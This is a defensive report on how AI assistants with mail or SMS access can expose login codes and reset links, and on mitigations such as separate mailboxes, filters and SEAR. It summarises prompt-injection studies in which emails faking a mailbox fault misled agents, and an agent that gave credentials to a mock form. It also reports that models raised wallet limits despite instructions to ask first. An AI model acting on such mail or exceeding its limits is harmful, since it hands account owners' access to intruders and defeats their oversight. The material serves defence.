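Google's published requirements don't include testing whether an email can mislead the model or whether an assistant would use a reset link unprompted. They also don't cover the browser, wallet or other connectors that the user might add later. The developer makes the demonstration video, so it shows the app working as intended. The rule about narrow scopes doesn't keep codes from the assistant either, because an assistant that summarises mail does need the body of each message. Verification therefore establishes that an app is what it claims to be and has passed a data security check, but the app may still expose the accounts on the owner's list.

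Many home-made agents skip the review. Google's *Restricted scope verification* exempts apps used only by their developer or by a few people the developer knows, apps still in testing, and apps for use within one organisation. Someone who connects their own agent to their Gmail sees a warning that Google hasn't verified the app, and can click past it.

### What the main assistants ask for

Until August 2026, Claude could search and summarise Gmail messages but not answer them. Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic then let it send email. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* now describes a connector that searches and reads mail, opens attachments, and drafts, sends, replies to and forwards messages. The connector's directory entry, Anthropic's *Gmail*, also lists a tool for creating mail filters. The intruders in Ritmeester's mailbox used such a filter to hide reset emails,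 although theirs also forwarded the messages.

A separate documentation page, also titled *Gmail*, still described the connector as read-only in October. Anyone who relied on it would have granted more access than they intended. Google's consent page was more accurate because it mentions permission to send email.

Anthropic lets the owner of a company's Claude account set each of a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual employees can't override the setting. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. But the setting restricts only Claude, not the Google permission, so if the company's grant from Google includes sending, a thief with the token could still send mail.

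OpenAI listed gmail.modify as ChatGPT's Gmail scope in August 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) pointed out that this scope allows much more than reading. It also reported that since 28 August, users on Plus and higher plans could connect several Google accounts at once, and concluded that a second account doubles ChatGPT's reach. A second mailbox can more than double the number of other accounts that can be taken over, because some can be opened only by someone who can read both mailboxes.

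ChatGPT can also start work when an email arrives. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that users on eligible paid plans can create a task that runs for every new Gmail message, or only for those with a certain sender or subject. TechRadar's reporter let it monitor all incoming mail and asked it to report only messages that created an obligation.

Tasks triggered by new mail remove the protection that infrequent checks give to short-lived codes. An hourly check would catch a ten-minute code requested at a random time in only one case out of six. A triggered task can run up to 30 times an hour, so it would normally read the code while it still worked. An outsider doesn't need to know when the task runs, because the reset message starts it.

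Filtering the trigger by sender helps, but it controls only when the task runs. Once the task starts, OpenAI gives it the access the user authorised for the Gmail connection, which covers the whole mailbox. An outsider who can forge or control a message from a permitted sender could start the task, and it could then read a password reset link that arrived a minute earlier.

The Outlook connection requests more access. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions, including reading, changing and sending mail, doing the same in shared mailboxes, and changing mailbox settings. Another, offline_access, lets the app keep using its access when the user isn't there. ChatGPT receives the full text of the messages it finds.

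Companies can limit this access. Administrators choose which actions ChatGPT may take, and can allow new read actions automatically while withholding new write actions. On Enterprise plans where the feature is available, they can also hide emails with certain sensitivity labels, which mark messages as confidential. A password reset email from an online shop won't normally have such a label unless the recipient's company has a system that adds one.

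Google's assistant, Gemini, is built into Gmail, so an administrator may decide for everyone in an organization whether it can read their mail. In July 2026, Google added a feature that revises drafts according to written instructions (Google, 2026). It was on by default for business customers whose administrators had enabled Gemini in Gmail and given Workspace Intelligence access to the mail. An employee might start using it without seeing a consent page.

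### Approval for writing but not for reading

Claude normally asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, but not before it searches or reads. A company can change the requirement to ask before sending, and a user can choose Auto mode, which lets Claude send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting called "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking but makes it ask before making changes. Users may also see a stricter option, "Always ask", which makes it ask before reading too, and looser options that automatically approve low-risk actions or all actions.

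There are good reasons to let an assistant read mail without asking each time. Summarizing a week's mail might take a hundred requests, and few people would judge them all with care. They would learn to click "Allow", and would probably do the same when the assistant asked to send something. Requests to send are also easier to judge, because the user can see the recipient and the text. If mail is the assistant's only tool, checking what it sends may be enough to stop it from leaking a verification code.

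That reasoning holds only if reading is harmless until the assistant writes something in the mailbox. In the invoice test and the Comet attack, the agents used other tools to enter or post the codes, so requiring approval only for writes by the mail connector would have stopped neither. ChatGPT's rules also cover actions in other connected apps, so they could catch more, unless the user has approved those actions in advance.

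Asking the user to approve every read would still be a poor remedy. The request would typically come before they knew what the messages contained, so someone who had just asked for a summary would have no reason to refuse. A request about a single message, such as "Open the password reset from your bank?", would be far more useful because the user would know whether they had asked for a reset. Neither company describes such a request, and offering one would require the product to recognise reset messages before the model sees them.

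Letting an assistant read mail without asking each time is therefore a reasonable default if it has no other tools and asks before it sends anything. That default is much harder to defend if the assistant also has a browser or wallet, or if it starts work unattended whenever an email arrives.

### Questions to ask at the consent page

Someone about to approve a mail connection can answer most of these from the consent page and the product's settings:

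1. Does the permission cover message bodies, only headers, or only the message that is open? If it covers only headers, which services put codes in their subject lines?
2. Which mailbox is it, and which accounts does that mailbox open? OpenAI advises users to choose the account that already has the information they need. The safest choice is a mailbox that has this information but receives no recovery messages.
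3. Is another mailbox already connected to the same assistant? If so, the owner should work out the exposed accounts for both together.
4. Can the assistant send, delete or filter mail as well as read it? Someone who wants only summaries should look for a product that asks for less.
5. Does the provider enforce the limit, or only the product? A setting in Claude or ChatGPT can stop the assistant from sending, but not a thief who has a token that allows it.
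6. Can the assistant read mail when nobody is using it? Scheduled tasks and tasks triggered by new mail both make this possible.
7. What else can the assistant use, and which of those tools act without approval? The answer changes whenever the owner adds a connector.
8. Has Google verified the app? If there is a warning that it hasn't, the owner is relying entirely on whoever wrote or installed it.
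9. Where do copies of the mail go? Anthropic keeps what Claude retrieves with the chat until the user deletes it. Disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops new access but leaves existing chats and saved memories in place.

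## What access to text messages lets an assistant see

Text messages arrive on the phone itself, so its operating system controls which programs can read them, whereas the mail provider controls which emails an assistant can fetch. Android allows programs much more access to texts than the iPhone does.

### Routes to the texts

On an Android phone, an assistant can come to read texts in five main ways:

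1. It holds the SMS permission. The user taps "Allow" once, and the app can then read every text on the phone, old and new.
2. It has notification access, which the user turns on in a settings screen. The app then sees what other apps show in their notifications, including the wording of incoming texts.
3. It is the phone's default assistant or default messaging app. Holding either role lets an app ask for the SMS permission under Google's rules.
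4. It runs on, or connects to, a companion device such as a watch or a car, whose app on the phone passes messages along.
5. It runs on a desktop computer that mirrors the phone. Microsoft's Phone Link, for example, shows an Android phone's texts and notifications on a Windows PC. An assistant that can see the PC's screen can read them there without any permission on the phone.

Notification access covers more than text messages. MITRE's *Access Notifications* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that notifications can contain one-time codes sent by SMS, email or other means. An assistant with notification access may therefore see emailed codes even if the owner has refused to connect it to their email.

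Android also has an accessibility service, meant for people with disabilities, which lets an app read the screen and tap buttons. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, a policy for Play store apps, bars its use by any app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions", a description that fits AI agents well. On Android 17, users can turn on Advanced Protection, a stricter security mode that blocks every app not labelled as an accessibility tool from using the service.

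The iPhone lacks the first three routes, at least in iOS 12. *On the Insecurity of SMS One-Time Password Messages against Local Attackers*, by Lei, Nan and colleagues, examined that version, which gave other companies' apps no way to read the SMS inbox. The keyboard offers the code from a new text, and the user taps it to fill in the current field. The other two routes exist in some form, because many watches display an iPhone's notifications and the owner can have texts appear on a Mac, where an assistant that can read the screen or files may see them.

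### Google Play's rule and its exceptions

Google Play lets an app request the SMS permission only while it is the phone's default messaging app or default assistant, and the app must stop using the permission once it loses that role. The app must also need the texts for its main purpose and can't use them for advertising. Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers* adds that the app must ask to become the default before it asks for the permission. An owner who wants an app as the default assistant but doesn't want it to read texts should therefore check its SMS permission separately.

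Google can make temporary exceptions for apps that can't do their main job any other way. Its list, as it stood in 2024, included:

- apps for companion devices, and apps that copy texts between a phone and a laptop;
- backup apps;
- device automation, meaning apps that carry out repetitive actions when a condition the user has set is met;
- customer records and message archives for businesses;
- apps that track spending through texts from a bank.

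Google refused other uses, including remote control of a phone, market research, and translating texts unless the app was the default. A general-purpose AI assistant that isn't the phone's default would have to fit one of the exceptions, and device automation looks like the closest fit.

A developer who writes as mogee describes that category in *My App Got Rejected for "Device Automation" on Google Play*. The app, ALL SMS, forwards incoming texts to another phone number, an email address or a web server. Google Play rejected it, and mogee reports that the policy requires developers to describe every automated action clearly. Forwarding has the same effect on an owner's accounts whether or not the app discloses it. If the woman with ten accounts forwarded her texts to her main mailbox, anyone who could read that mailbox could also read her texts, which would expose nine of her accounts instead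 of five.

The rule applies only to apps from Google Play, so a home-made agent, or one that its owner installs from a website, doesn't have to follow it.

### What researchers got past in 2020

In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021, Lei and colleagues examined how an ordinary-looking app on a victim's phone could pass texted login codes to an intruder. Of the 100 most popular communication apps on Google Play in May 2020, 24 accepted a texted code as the only proof of identity. These findings explain why Google later added technical limits.

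The researchers showed 57 Android users the request for SMS access and asked what tapping "Allow" would let the app do. Of these users, 91 per cent knew the app could read their texts. Only 39 per cent thought it could get into their WhatsApp or Telegram accounts, and 58 per cent wrongly believed it would reveal their location. Some of the 39 per cent were probably guessing.

Lei and colleagues also got around Google's review of new apps. They submitted an app that met the rules, waited several days for approval, and then published an update that could silently read texts and upload them. Google accepted the update within hours. The researchers made the harmful part work only on their own phones. They also submitted an app that did nothing except ask for notification access, and Google accepted it without extra checks. Google's current policy forbids apps to get SMS data by other means, which,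 as worded, covers reading texts through notifications.

In another experiment, the attack needed no phone permissions. Participants signed up for a made-up app on a simulated phone and received a code that was really for Telegram, a messaging service. Between 45 and 71 per cent of each group entered the code, including in the group whose screen named the wrong app. Someone who pastes a code into a chat with an assistant takes much the same risk, and the iPhone's stricter design doesn't prevent it.

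Google already had a safer way to deliver codes, called SMS Retriever. The service sending the code adds an 11-character string to the text that identifies its own app, and Android passes the message to that app without any permission. But Lei and colleagues found that Android also saved the message in the normal inbox, where any app with the SMS permission could read it. Some services also let the app tell them which string to add, so a malicious app could supply its own. The researchers searched 140,586 apps and found 36, including Telegram and KakaoTalk, that misused this or two similar methods in ways that could let a malicious app take over accounts.

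### Hidden codes in notifications

Android closed part of the notification route first. Google (2024) announced that Android 15 would hide one-time codes in notifications from most apps, with exceptions such as apps for watches. Those apps now receive a line saying that Android has hidden the content.

According to Android Authority's *Android 15 blocked Phone Link from mirroring sensitive notifications* (2025), three kinds of app can still see the codes: those signed by the phone's manufacturer, the default home screen app, and companion apps for wearables and computers. Phone Link also lost access to the codes at first. Microsoft restored it in 2025, but only on phones that come with its Link to Windows app installed, such as the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. The owner must accept a request on the phone that mentions reading all notifications, including messages and photos.

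Owners of other phones can see the codes on a PC again by turning off the part of Android that processes notifications. That would probably also show the codes to every other app with notification access, so the convenience isn't worth the risk.

The protection also depends on Android recognising a code. Kosmala (2025), in *Sensitive notification content hidden from AutoResponder since Android 15 (fixable)*, warns users of an automatic reply app that the detection isn't fully reliable. It may hide ordinary messages and, presumably, miss some codes.

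### The three-hour delay

The SMS permission needed a different fix, because an app that holds it reads the inbox directly. When a text containing a code arrives, Android hides it from most apps for three hours. It doesn't notify them of the text, and leaves it out when they search the inbox. The owner and the app that the code is for still see the text as usual.

The delay originally covered mainly SMS Retriever messages. Android 17, released in 2026, extends it in two steps, and the difference between them matters to anyone judging an assistant:

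- Google's *Behavior changes* page for all apps adds WebOTP messages, which name the website that the code is for. This applies to every app on an Android 17 phone, however old the app is.
- The companion *Behavior changes* page, for apps that target Android 17, adds ordinary texts that contain a code. An app targets a version when its developer declares that it was built for it. One that still targets Android 16 can read these codes at once, even on an Android 17 phone.

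Many services send a six-digit code in an ordinary sentence, so the second step probably covers a large share of real codes. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) says more simply that Android now hides codes from most apps for three hours. An owner can't easily tell which Android version an app targets.

The exemptions matter most for AI assistants. Google's *Telephony.Sms*, a reference page for programmers, lists the apps that can read SMS Retriever messages immediately if they have the SMS permission, including the default messaging app, the default assistant, the default phone app, apps from the mobile carrier, companion device apps and apps built into the system. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* reports that default messaging apps, digital assistants and companion apps are also exempt from the wider delay.

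Google Play's rule therefore pushes assistants that need to read texts towards the default role, which removes the delay. The delay mainly affects apps that Google has allowed under an exception, such as backup or automation apps, and apps from outside the store.

| How the assistant reads texts on Android 17 | When it sees a new code |
|---|---|
| SMS permission, app targets Android 17 | After three hours |
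| SMS permission, app targets an older version | After three hours for SMS Retriever and WebOTP messages, at once for ordinary texts |
| Notification access | Hidden, if Android recognises the code and the app isn't a trusted one |
| Default assistant or messaging app, with SMS permission | At once |
| Companion device app, with SMS permission | At once |
| Phone Link notifications on a PC | At once, if the phone came with Link to Windows and the owner has allowed it |

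Android 17 also stops most apps from reading end-to-end encrypted messages, according to Google's list of changes. Ordinary SMS isn't encrypted this way, so texted codes still depend on the three-hour delay for protection.

### A ten-minute code and a day-long link

If a service texts a code that is valid for ten minutes, an app subject to the delay first sees it after 180 minutes, 170 minutes after it expired. Checking the inbox more often or timing the request doesn't help. For short-lived codes, the delay works about as well as hiding the message altogether.

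Android probably lets an app read a text immediately if it contains a reset link but no code. Google's pages describe messages that contain one-time codes, and none of them mentions links. A text with both a code and a link should be held back whole, because Android withholds the message and not just the digits. Even if Android delayed a reset link by three hours, a link valid for 24 hours would leave the app 21 hours to use it or pass it to someone who would.

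Read access to the woman's texts opened three of the ten accounts in the list. If the codes last ten minutes and the delay applies, the assistant opens none of them. If she also lets it read her main mailbox, it opens five accounts, the same number as with the mailbox alone, instead of the nine it would open without the delay. If she makes it her phone's default assistant and gives it the SMS permission, it can open all nine again.

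### Links that still worked years later

Services text links for many purposes besides password resets, such as viewing an order or an insurance quote. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal data these links expose. They collected about 33 million texts from public SMS gateways, which are websites that lend out phone numbers and publish the texts those numbers receive. The texts contained 322,949 different links, which the researchers opened in July 2025, at least a year after the texts had arrived. They used a language model to find pages that seemed to show personal data, and two people checked each page.

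They confirmed 701 such links, from 177 services. In 172 of the services, the link contained a token that let anyone who held it see the data. Most of the pages were read-only, but 15 services let the visitor edit personal details and six gave access to the user's account (one service did both).

That service was the job site iHire, which has since fixed the problem. Its texts about job applications linked to a page with a greeting and a "Continue" button. Pressing the button opened the user's logged-in profile, where a visitor could change the email address and password without further proof of identity. An assistant asked to check on a job application could easily have pressed it. iHire's tokens had only five letters and digits, which allow at most about 916 million combinations, or 30 bits, compared with 128 bits for a well-made reset token. An outsider can guess tokens that short without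 access to anyone's texts, and the researchers reached another user's account on their second guess.

The count of six services is a minimum. The researchers waited a year to exclude one-time and short-lived links, which include most password resets and sign-in links. They also saw only services that people use with borrowed phone numbers, and few people would give one to their bank. The study therefore can't show how many services text links that open accounts when they are first sent.

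Some old texts stay dangerous. Of the 701 links, 46 per cent were at least two years old and still worked. That figure covers only links that survived, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all such links last two years. Neither a three-hour delay nor checking messages only once a day makes a difference for links that last that long. An assistant that can search the whole inbox may find them all.

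Old texts also supply the facts that other services ask for. A debt company in the study required a surname and a date of birth before it showed a customer's records. Danish and colleagues found the surname in another text to the same number, which left only the date of birth to guess. Someone under 80 has about 29,000 possible dates of birth, and the site didn't block the researchers' ten automated attempts.

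Owners can't count on services to withdraw the links. The researchers found a way to contact 150 of the 177 services. Eighteen replied, and seven fixed the problem.

### Why texts can matter more than mail

Fewer websites let someone into an account using only a phone than using only email, so reading texts often gives direct access to fewer accounts. However, one of those accounts may be the owner's email. Google lists "Google Account sign-in and recovery" among the reasons its software on Android phones reads texts, so a phone number can be one way to get back into Gmail. Permission to read texts can therefore lead to full control of the owner's email, even if the owner has never connected a mail account to the assistant.

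Access to email leads to control of the phone number less often than the reverse. The exception to look for is the mobile carrier's website, where a customer may be able to move the number to another SIM card. If an emailed reset link is enough to log in there, someone who can read the owner's email could start receiving their texts as well, so the owner's list of accounts should include the carrier.

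Whether texts or email are riskier to share depends on how the assistant reads them. On an Android 17 phone, an ordinary app with the SMS permission receives most codes too late to use them, while an app with gmail.readonly can read every emailed code and link immediately. If a texted code can recover the mailbox, sharing texts with a default assistant, a companion device or a PC that mirrors the phone is at least as dangerous as sharing email. The owner can check whether a texted code is enough by starting account recovery on a device that has never logged in to the mailbox.

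## Keeping codes and reset links away from the assistant

An owner who has listed the exposed accounts and still wants an assistant can limit the mail that reaches it. The methods differ mainly in who or what has to recognise a security message. With a separate mailbox, nobody has to, because codes and reset links never arrive there. With forwarding, the owner decides in advance which mail to share, and with per-message access, the owner decides each time. A filter relies on software to recognise security messages, and a written instruction relies on the model. Broadly, methods that let the assistant see more mail fail more easily.

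### A mailbox of its own

An inbox owner can create a new email address, connect the assistant to it, and never register it as a login or recovery address. No account then accepts messages sent there as proof of identity. In the case of the woman with ten accounts, this reduces the number of exposed accounts from five to zero. Nous Research's *Give Your Agent Its Own Email Address*, a guide for users of its Hermes agent, tells them to create a fresh mailbox and "never hand it your personal inbox".

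Nylas, which sells email software to developers, says the owner can also tell the agent's messages from their own and shut the agent down without logging out of their own mail. The separate shutdown matters mainly for assistants that log in with a mailbox password, because OAuth already lets an owner withdraw one app's access.

Nylas concedes that a separate mailbox doesn't suit an owner who wants help sorting their real inbox. It works better for a defined job, such as corresponding with suppliers or collecting newsletters.

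Giving the assistant its own mailbox protects the owner only while that mailbox stays separate. A Gmail address with a plus sign and an extra word delivers to the same inbox, so it doesn't qualify. The owner can safely use the main mailbox to recover the assistant's, but if the assistant's mailbox can recover the main one, a single code sent there may open everything. Accounts opened with the assistant's address can also become a risk later. If the assistant uses it to join a shop and the owner then saves a card there, that account is exposed.

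### Forwarding only chosen mail

The owner can share some mail with the assistant by setting a rule in the main mailbox, for example one that forwards messages from courier companies to the assistant's address. The mail provider applies the rule, and the assistant has no access to the main mailbox, so a misled assistant can't change the rule to forward more mail.

A forwarding rule should list the mail the assistant may receive. A rule that forwards everything except password resets exposes an account whenever a reset email has unexpected wording. A rule that forwards only mail from three chosen couriers may miss a delivery notice, but that is a nuisance the owner can fix.

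A rule that selects emails by sender alone would also let in a shop's reset links, so it should require a word such as "shipped" in the subject too. That would keep most reset emails out.

With forwarding, the assistant can't search older mail, and it misses mail from new senders until the owner adds them. Its replies also come from an address that the owner's contacts don't know.

Delaying the assistant's access to mail removes the need to recognise security messages. A small script can copy messages to the assistant's mailbox once they are a day old, an age limit that Google's and Microsoft's permissions don't offer. This works for any sender and in any language because it relies only on codes expiring. However, the assistant can't see mail from the same day, and the delay would have to be longer than a week to cover the longest-lasting recovery links that Rao and Sonkeri found. The script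 needs access to the main mailbox, but it follows fixed rules, so it won't act on instructions in a malicious email.

An intruder might also add a forwarding rule. Google (2023) extended its "Verify it's you" checks to adding a forwarding address, creating or editing a filter, and turning on IMAP. Google shows the check only when it judges the session risky, so an assistant working in the owner's usual browser may not trigger it.

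### One message at a time

Gmail add-ons share mail with their developer only when the user takes action (Wen, 2018, *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*). Copying a single message into a chat with an assistant that isn't connected to the user's mail limits sharing in much the same way, and works with any mail provider.

This rules out weekly summaries, searches and anything that runs unattended. The owner also has to find the relevant message, which may be the task they wanted help with.

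This safeguard fails when the owner shares the wrong message. Someone who receives a reset email they didn't request might share it with the assistant to ask whether it is genuine, which gives the assistant a working link. They can ask safely by copying only the sender and the wording, without the link.

### A filter between the mailbox and the model

A filter removes security messages and lets the assistant work with the rest of the inbox. The filtering program holds the access token, and the assistant must get mail through that program. In *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor*, Poehnelt describes the principle as "Instead of trying to secure the model, I secure the tool." The filter has to run outside the model because a model can't reveal text it never received, even if an email contains instructions that manipulate it.

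ryanfren, in *AgentCloak*, offers a filter of this kind. Agents can search and read mail and write drafts through it, but can't send. By default it blocks messages that match any of 34 subject patterns for resets, codes and login alerts, or 13 sender patterns such as addresses beginning with "fraud@". The owner can also restrict the agent to chosen folders. Poehnelt's version sends each email to Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that blocks suspected prompt injections and replaces passwords with placeholders. A reset link doesn't look like a password, so such a filter may need a separate rule for links.

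Filters also remove mail that the owner wants the assistant to see. AgentCloak's default settings block bank statements and payment confirmations, so an assistant couldn't track spending until the owner stopped blocking that category. The assistant couldn't warn the owner about a real login alert either.

A filter doesn't help if the assistant has another route to the mail, such as an ordinary Gmail connector left on or a browser logged in to Gmail. An assistant that can run commands on the same computer may also be able to reach the filter's controls. AgentCloak has a command that resets the password for its settings page, so running AgentCloak on a different machine is safer. The filter's access tokens also need protection.

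### What filters miss

Nylas publishes a recipe for finding login codes in email, the same task that a filter has to perform. It looks for subjects containing "code", "verif", "one-time" or "passcode". Here is how those words would handle some invented messages:

| Subject line | What the message contains | Do the words catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Your verification code | A login code | Yes |
| Log in to Fenwick Books | A sign-in link | No |
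| Twój kod logowania (Polish for "Your login code") | A login code | No |
| 482913 is your Fenwick login | A code in the subject itself | No |
| Your discount code is inside | An advertisement | Yes, wrongly |

A longer list of patterns would catch more of these, but it would still miss wording that nobody had anticipated. The Fenwick code would also get past a filter that detects the message but removes only its body. Poehnelt avoids this by joining the subject and body before checking them.

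Lists of senders have a similar weakness. A filter that matches a shop's usual address may miss its reset emails if the shop changes its email-sending company, and the list won't include the sender for an account the owner has forgotten.

Nylas warns that banks and business services sometimes vary the format of their codes, and it uses a language model for emails that its patterns can't handle. A filter could do the same. This second model would be harder to mislead than the assistant because the service writes the reset email. An outsider could influence its text only where the service repeats something they typed, such as a name.

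No published study seems to have measured how often a filter misses emailed codes and links. The closest figure comes from texts that British phone users had reported as suspicious. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) identified one-time codes by searching for "otp" and "verification code". This method had an F1 score of 91 per cent for codes when compared with human labels on 384 random texts.

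The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that are codes, with recall R, the share of real codes that the method flags: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For an F1 of 0.91, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, which gives R = 0.91/(2 − 0.91) ≈ 0.835. The method therefore missed at most about 16.5 per cent of the codes in the sample, and possibly none. The texts were in English, and the test didn't measure how well the method detects sign-in links, so an email filter could do worse.

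Even a filter with a low miss rate can leave accounts exposed. A service tends to send the same reset email every time, so a filter that misses it once will probably keep missing it. If an owner has 40 accounts that can be reset by email alone, and the filter fails on 5 per cent of services, two accounts stay exposed on average. The chance that none does is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. An outsider who can request resets can try all 40 accounts to find an exposed one.

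Owners can test whether an assistant can see reset links by requesting a reset on each important account and asking the assistant to find the email. The assistant used for the test should have no tools besides inbox access, and the owner should let the link expire afterwards.

Mail providers are better placed to filter out codes and reset links. Bhatia (2026) reports in *This tiny Gmail update makes dealing with verification codes much easier* that the Gmail app now finds verification codes and offers to copy them, so Google can already recognise at least some of the messages that a filter should withhold.

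Touil's *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (2026) reports that from 1 February 2027, agents must use Google's own Workspace servers instead of the general Gmail programming interface. These servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who said the change could make agents harder to build. The change doesn't by itself hide codes, but Google could add a filter to the servers that covers every agent using them.

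### SEAR: a second proof before the email opens

A filter has to guess which messages are sensitive. In 2020, Li and colleagues proposed that services label them instead. Under their protocol, Secure Email Account Recovery (SEAR), the mail provider asks for a further proof of identity before it reveals a recovery message:

1. The customer asks a service to reset a password.
2. The service adds a header, "Recover:1", to the reset email and signs the message with DKIM, a common standard that lets a mail provider check which domain sent a message.
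3. The mail provider checks the signature and the header. If both are valid, it stores the original token and replaces the body of the email with a link to its own page.
4. The customer opens that link and gives the provider a second proof, such as a texted code.
5. The provider reveals the original reset link, which the customer uses as normal.

The replacement link lets SEAR work with existing mail programs, which fetch messages by IMAP or POP3 and can't ask for extra proof for a single message. An AI connector would also receive only the replacement. The signature stops strangers from labeling phishing emails, which customers might trust more because of the extra check.

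Li and colleagues built a prototype on Postfix, an open-source mail server, and sent it 10,000 recovery emails. These took 8.1 per cent more processing time on average than 10,000 normal emails on an unmodified server. The medians were almost identical, so a minority of slow messages probably explains the higher average. The replacement link took up 32 bytes, or 1.16 per cent of an average email. Only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of messages in the researchers' own mailboxes concerned password recovery, so the overhead across all mail would be tiny. AVISPA, an automated protocol checker, found no way for an intruder who had the mailbox password but not the second proof to get the reset link.

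The main obstacle is therefore adoption rather than cost. SEAR protects a message only if both the service and the mail provider have adopted it. Otherwise, the reset email arrives as usual. Li and colleagues expected competition for security-minded customers to spread the protocol, but a service or mail provider that adopts it first gains nothing until the other side adopts it too.

The prototype also left out the second-proof step, which the researchers considered a mature technique, so their results don't show how often customers would get stuck there. It replaced the body of the email but not the subject, so a code in the subject line would still reach the assistant. The second proof must also be something the assistant can't access, which rules out texted codes if the assistant reads texts. SEAR covers recovery emails, and extending it to login codes and sign-in links would add a step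 to logins, which are much more frequent than account recovery.

### Products that hold resets back

Material Security sells organisations a similar protection that doesn't need services to label their mail. Okta's *Material Security* (2021) describes an early version, which delivered a reset email only after the employee confirmed through Okta's login system that they had requested the reset. This was meant to stop intruders who had broken into a mailbox. Material Security now also markets the idea as a control on AI agents, hiding resets and sign-in links until a person passes a second-factor prompt.

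Material Security's *Password Reset Protection* says the software recognises account messages "from the most common business applications". Those services don't have to change anything, but the software may miss a small shop's reset email that SEAR would cover if the shop adopted the label.

With the recommended setup, rules in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 divert the messages before delivery. Without it, Material Security protects them promptly after they arrive, but an assistant that starts work on every new email might read the code before then.

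The recommended setup needs an extra account to receive the diverted mail. Material Security's *Enable Email Identity Protection* suggests that this account could keep messages for 30 days or less. The account collects reset emails from across the organisation, so no assistant should be able to read it. After an employee passes the check, the original message returns to their mailbox, where the assistant can see it. Even a single-use link is still a risk at that point unless the employee has already used it.

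### Google's Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection is a free Google setting for people at risk of targeted attacks. It requires a passkey or a security key (a small device used for logging in) and blocks most outside apps from Gmail. SEAR would hide a few messages from every reader, whereas Advanced Protection hides the whole inbox from most outside apps, so it doesn't need to recognise security mail and can't miss any.

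Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* states that only "verified third-party apps" can reach sensitive data. This seems to mean more than passing Google's ordinary review. Shortwave, an AI email program, tells customers they can't use it with an enrolled personal account. For organisations, Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program* lists the apps trusted by default as Google's own, Apple's iOS apps, Apple Mail on the Mac and Mozilla Thunderbird, and administrators can add others.

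Advanced Protection would also interfere with a home-made filter such as AgentCloak, which can reach Gmail through OAuth, a script in the owner's Google account, or an app password (a separate password for one mail program). The setting blocks unapproved apps, may block scripts that request access to mail, and revokes app passwords.

Google's own apps keep their access under Advanced Protection, so it doesn't stop Gemini from reading mail. An assistant in a logged-in browser could still read whatever the owner can see, and one running on the owner's computer might read the copies of messages that Thunderbird stores there.

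| Protection | How it identifies security mail | What it does to that mail | Does it stop someone with a stolen mailbox token? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR | The service labels it | Replaces the body until the owner gives a second proof | Yes | The service and mail provider must both adopt it |
| Material Security | Its software recognises common services | Hides it until a person passes a check | Yes, for messages it catches | Less common services |
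| AgentCloak | Subject and sender patterns | Withholds it from the agent | No | Unexpected wording and other routes to the mailbox |
| Advanced Protection | It doesn't need to | Blocks most outside apps from all mail | Blocked apps have no token to steal | Trusted apps and assistants in the browser |

Monaco's *Error*, a help page for customers whom Google has blocked from connecting an account enrolled in Advanced Protection, suggests either turning off that protection or connecting a different mailbox. Connecting a different mailbox is better for anyone whose main mailbox can be used to get into other accounts, because the main account stays protected.

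### Asking the model to ignore security mail

The owner can also tell the assistant not to open or repeat reset links and codes. This breaks nothing, and it may stop the assistant from accidentally copying a code into a summary. But the messages still reach the model, and the instruction doesn't stop a thief who has the access token.

Most models in the wallet test by Breckenridge and colleagues raised a limit at least once despite instructions to stop and ask. A model that follows its instructions in simple tests may still break them under a better attack. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, emails that directly told an agent to do something harmful succeeded in only about 5 to 8 per cent of trials. Emails that faked a technical fault in the mailbox and presented the harmful action as the repair had a 74 per cent success rate. Most general-purpose defences failed against these emails, but the researchers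 blocked them with a step that checked whether the fault was real.

*Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes an agent that was given a mock web form asking for an email address and also supplied a password and two access credentials, unprompted. The agent ran on an "uncensored" model, so mainstream models would probably do better, but the instruction's reliability still depends on the model.

### Agents that need the codes

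Some agents are supposed to log in to accounts, and withholding codes stops them from working. Barraclough, writing for Nylas, points out that an agent that can't read email can't sign up for services, complete two-factor logins or recover accounts when its access expires. Barraclough calls the inbox "a credential store", which is a good reason to give such an agent its own inbox instead of access to a person's.

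Several firms sell inboxes for this purpose. AgentMail promotes an address that only the agent holds, so that the agent can receive verification codes and finish sign-ups. In Nylas' recipe, an ordinary program usually extracts the code and passes it to whatever is waiting to log in, so the email needn't reach the agent's model. Nylas also tells developers never to log the codes, because "OTPs [one-time passwords] are credentials".

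A code-reading inbox is reasonable when the accounts belong to the agent and little depends on them. A software company might use one to test its sign-up page with invented customers. Mailinator, which sells such inboxes, advises customers to limit agents to test inboxes and generally keep them away from production email, meaning the mail of a live business. Outside testing, the owner should check that:

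- the mailbox receives no login or recovery messages for a person's own accounts;
- losing every account the agent opens would be tolerable, because whoever takes over the mailbox may get them all;
- none of the codes approve something the agent shouldn't decide, such as raising its own spending limit;
- the mailbox accepts mail only from expected senders, where the provider allows this.

Inbox access is harder to justify for an agent that works in the owner's existing accounts. If the agent is booking a flight through the owner's airline account, the owner can log in or type in the one code it needs. The agent then has access to one account rather than to codes for many, but the owner has to be present. If the work must run unattended, a separate account with limited permissions is safer than access to the owner's inbox.

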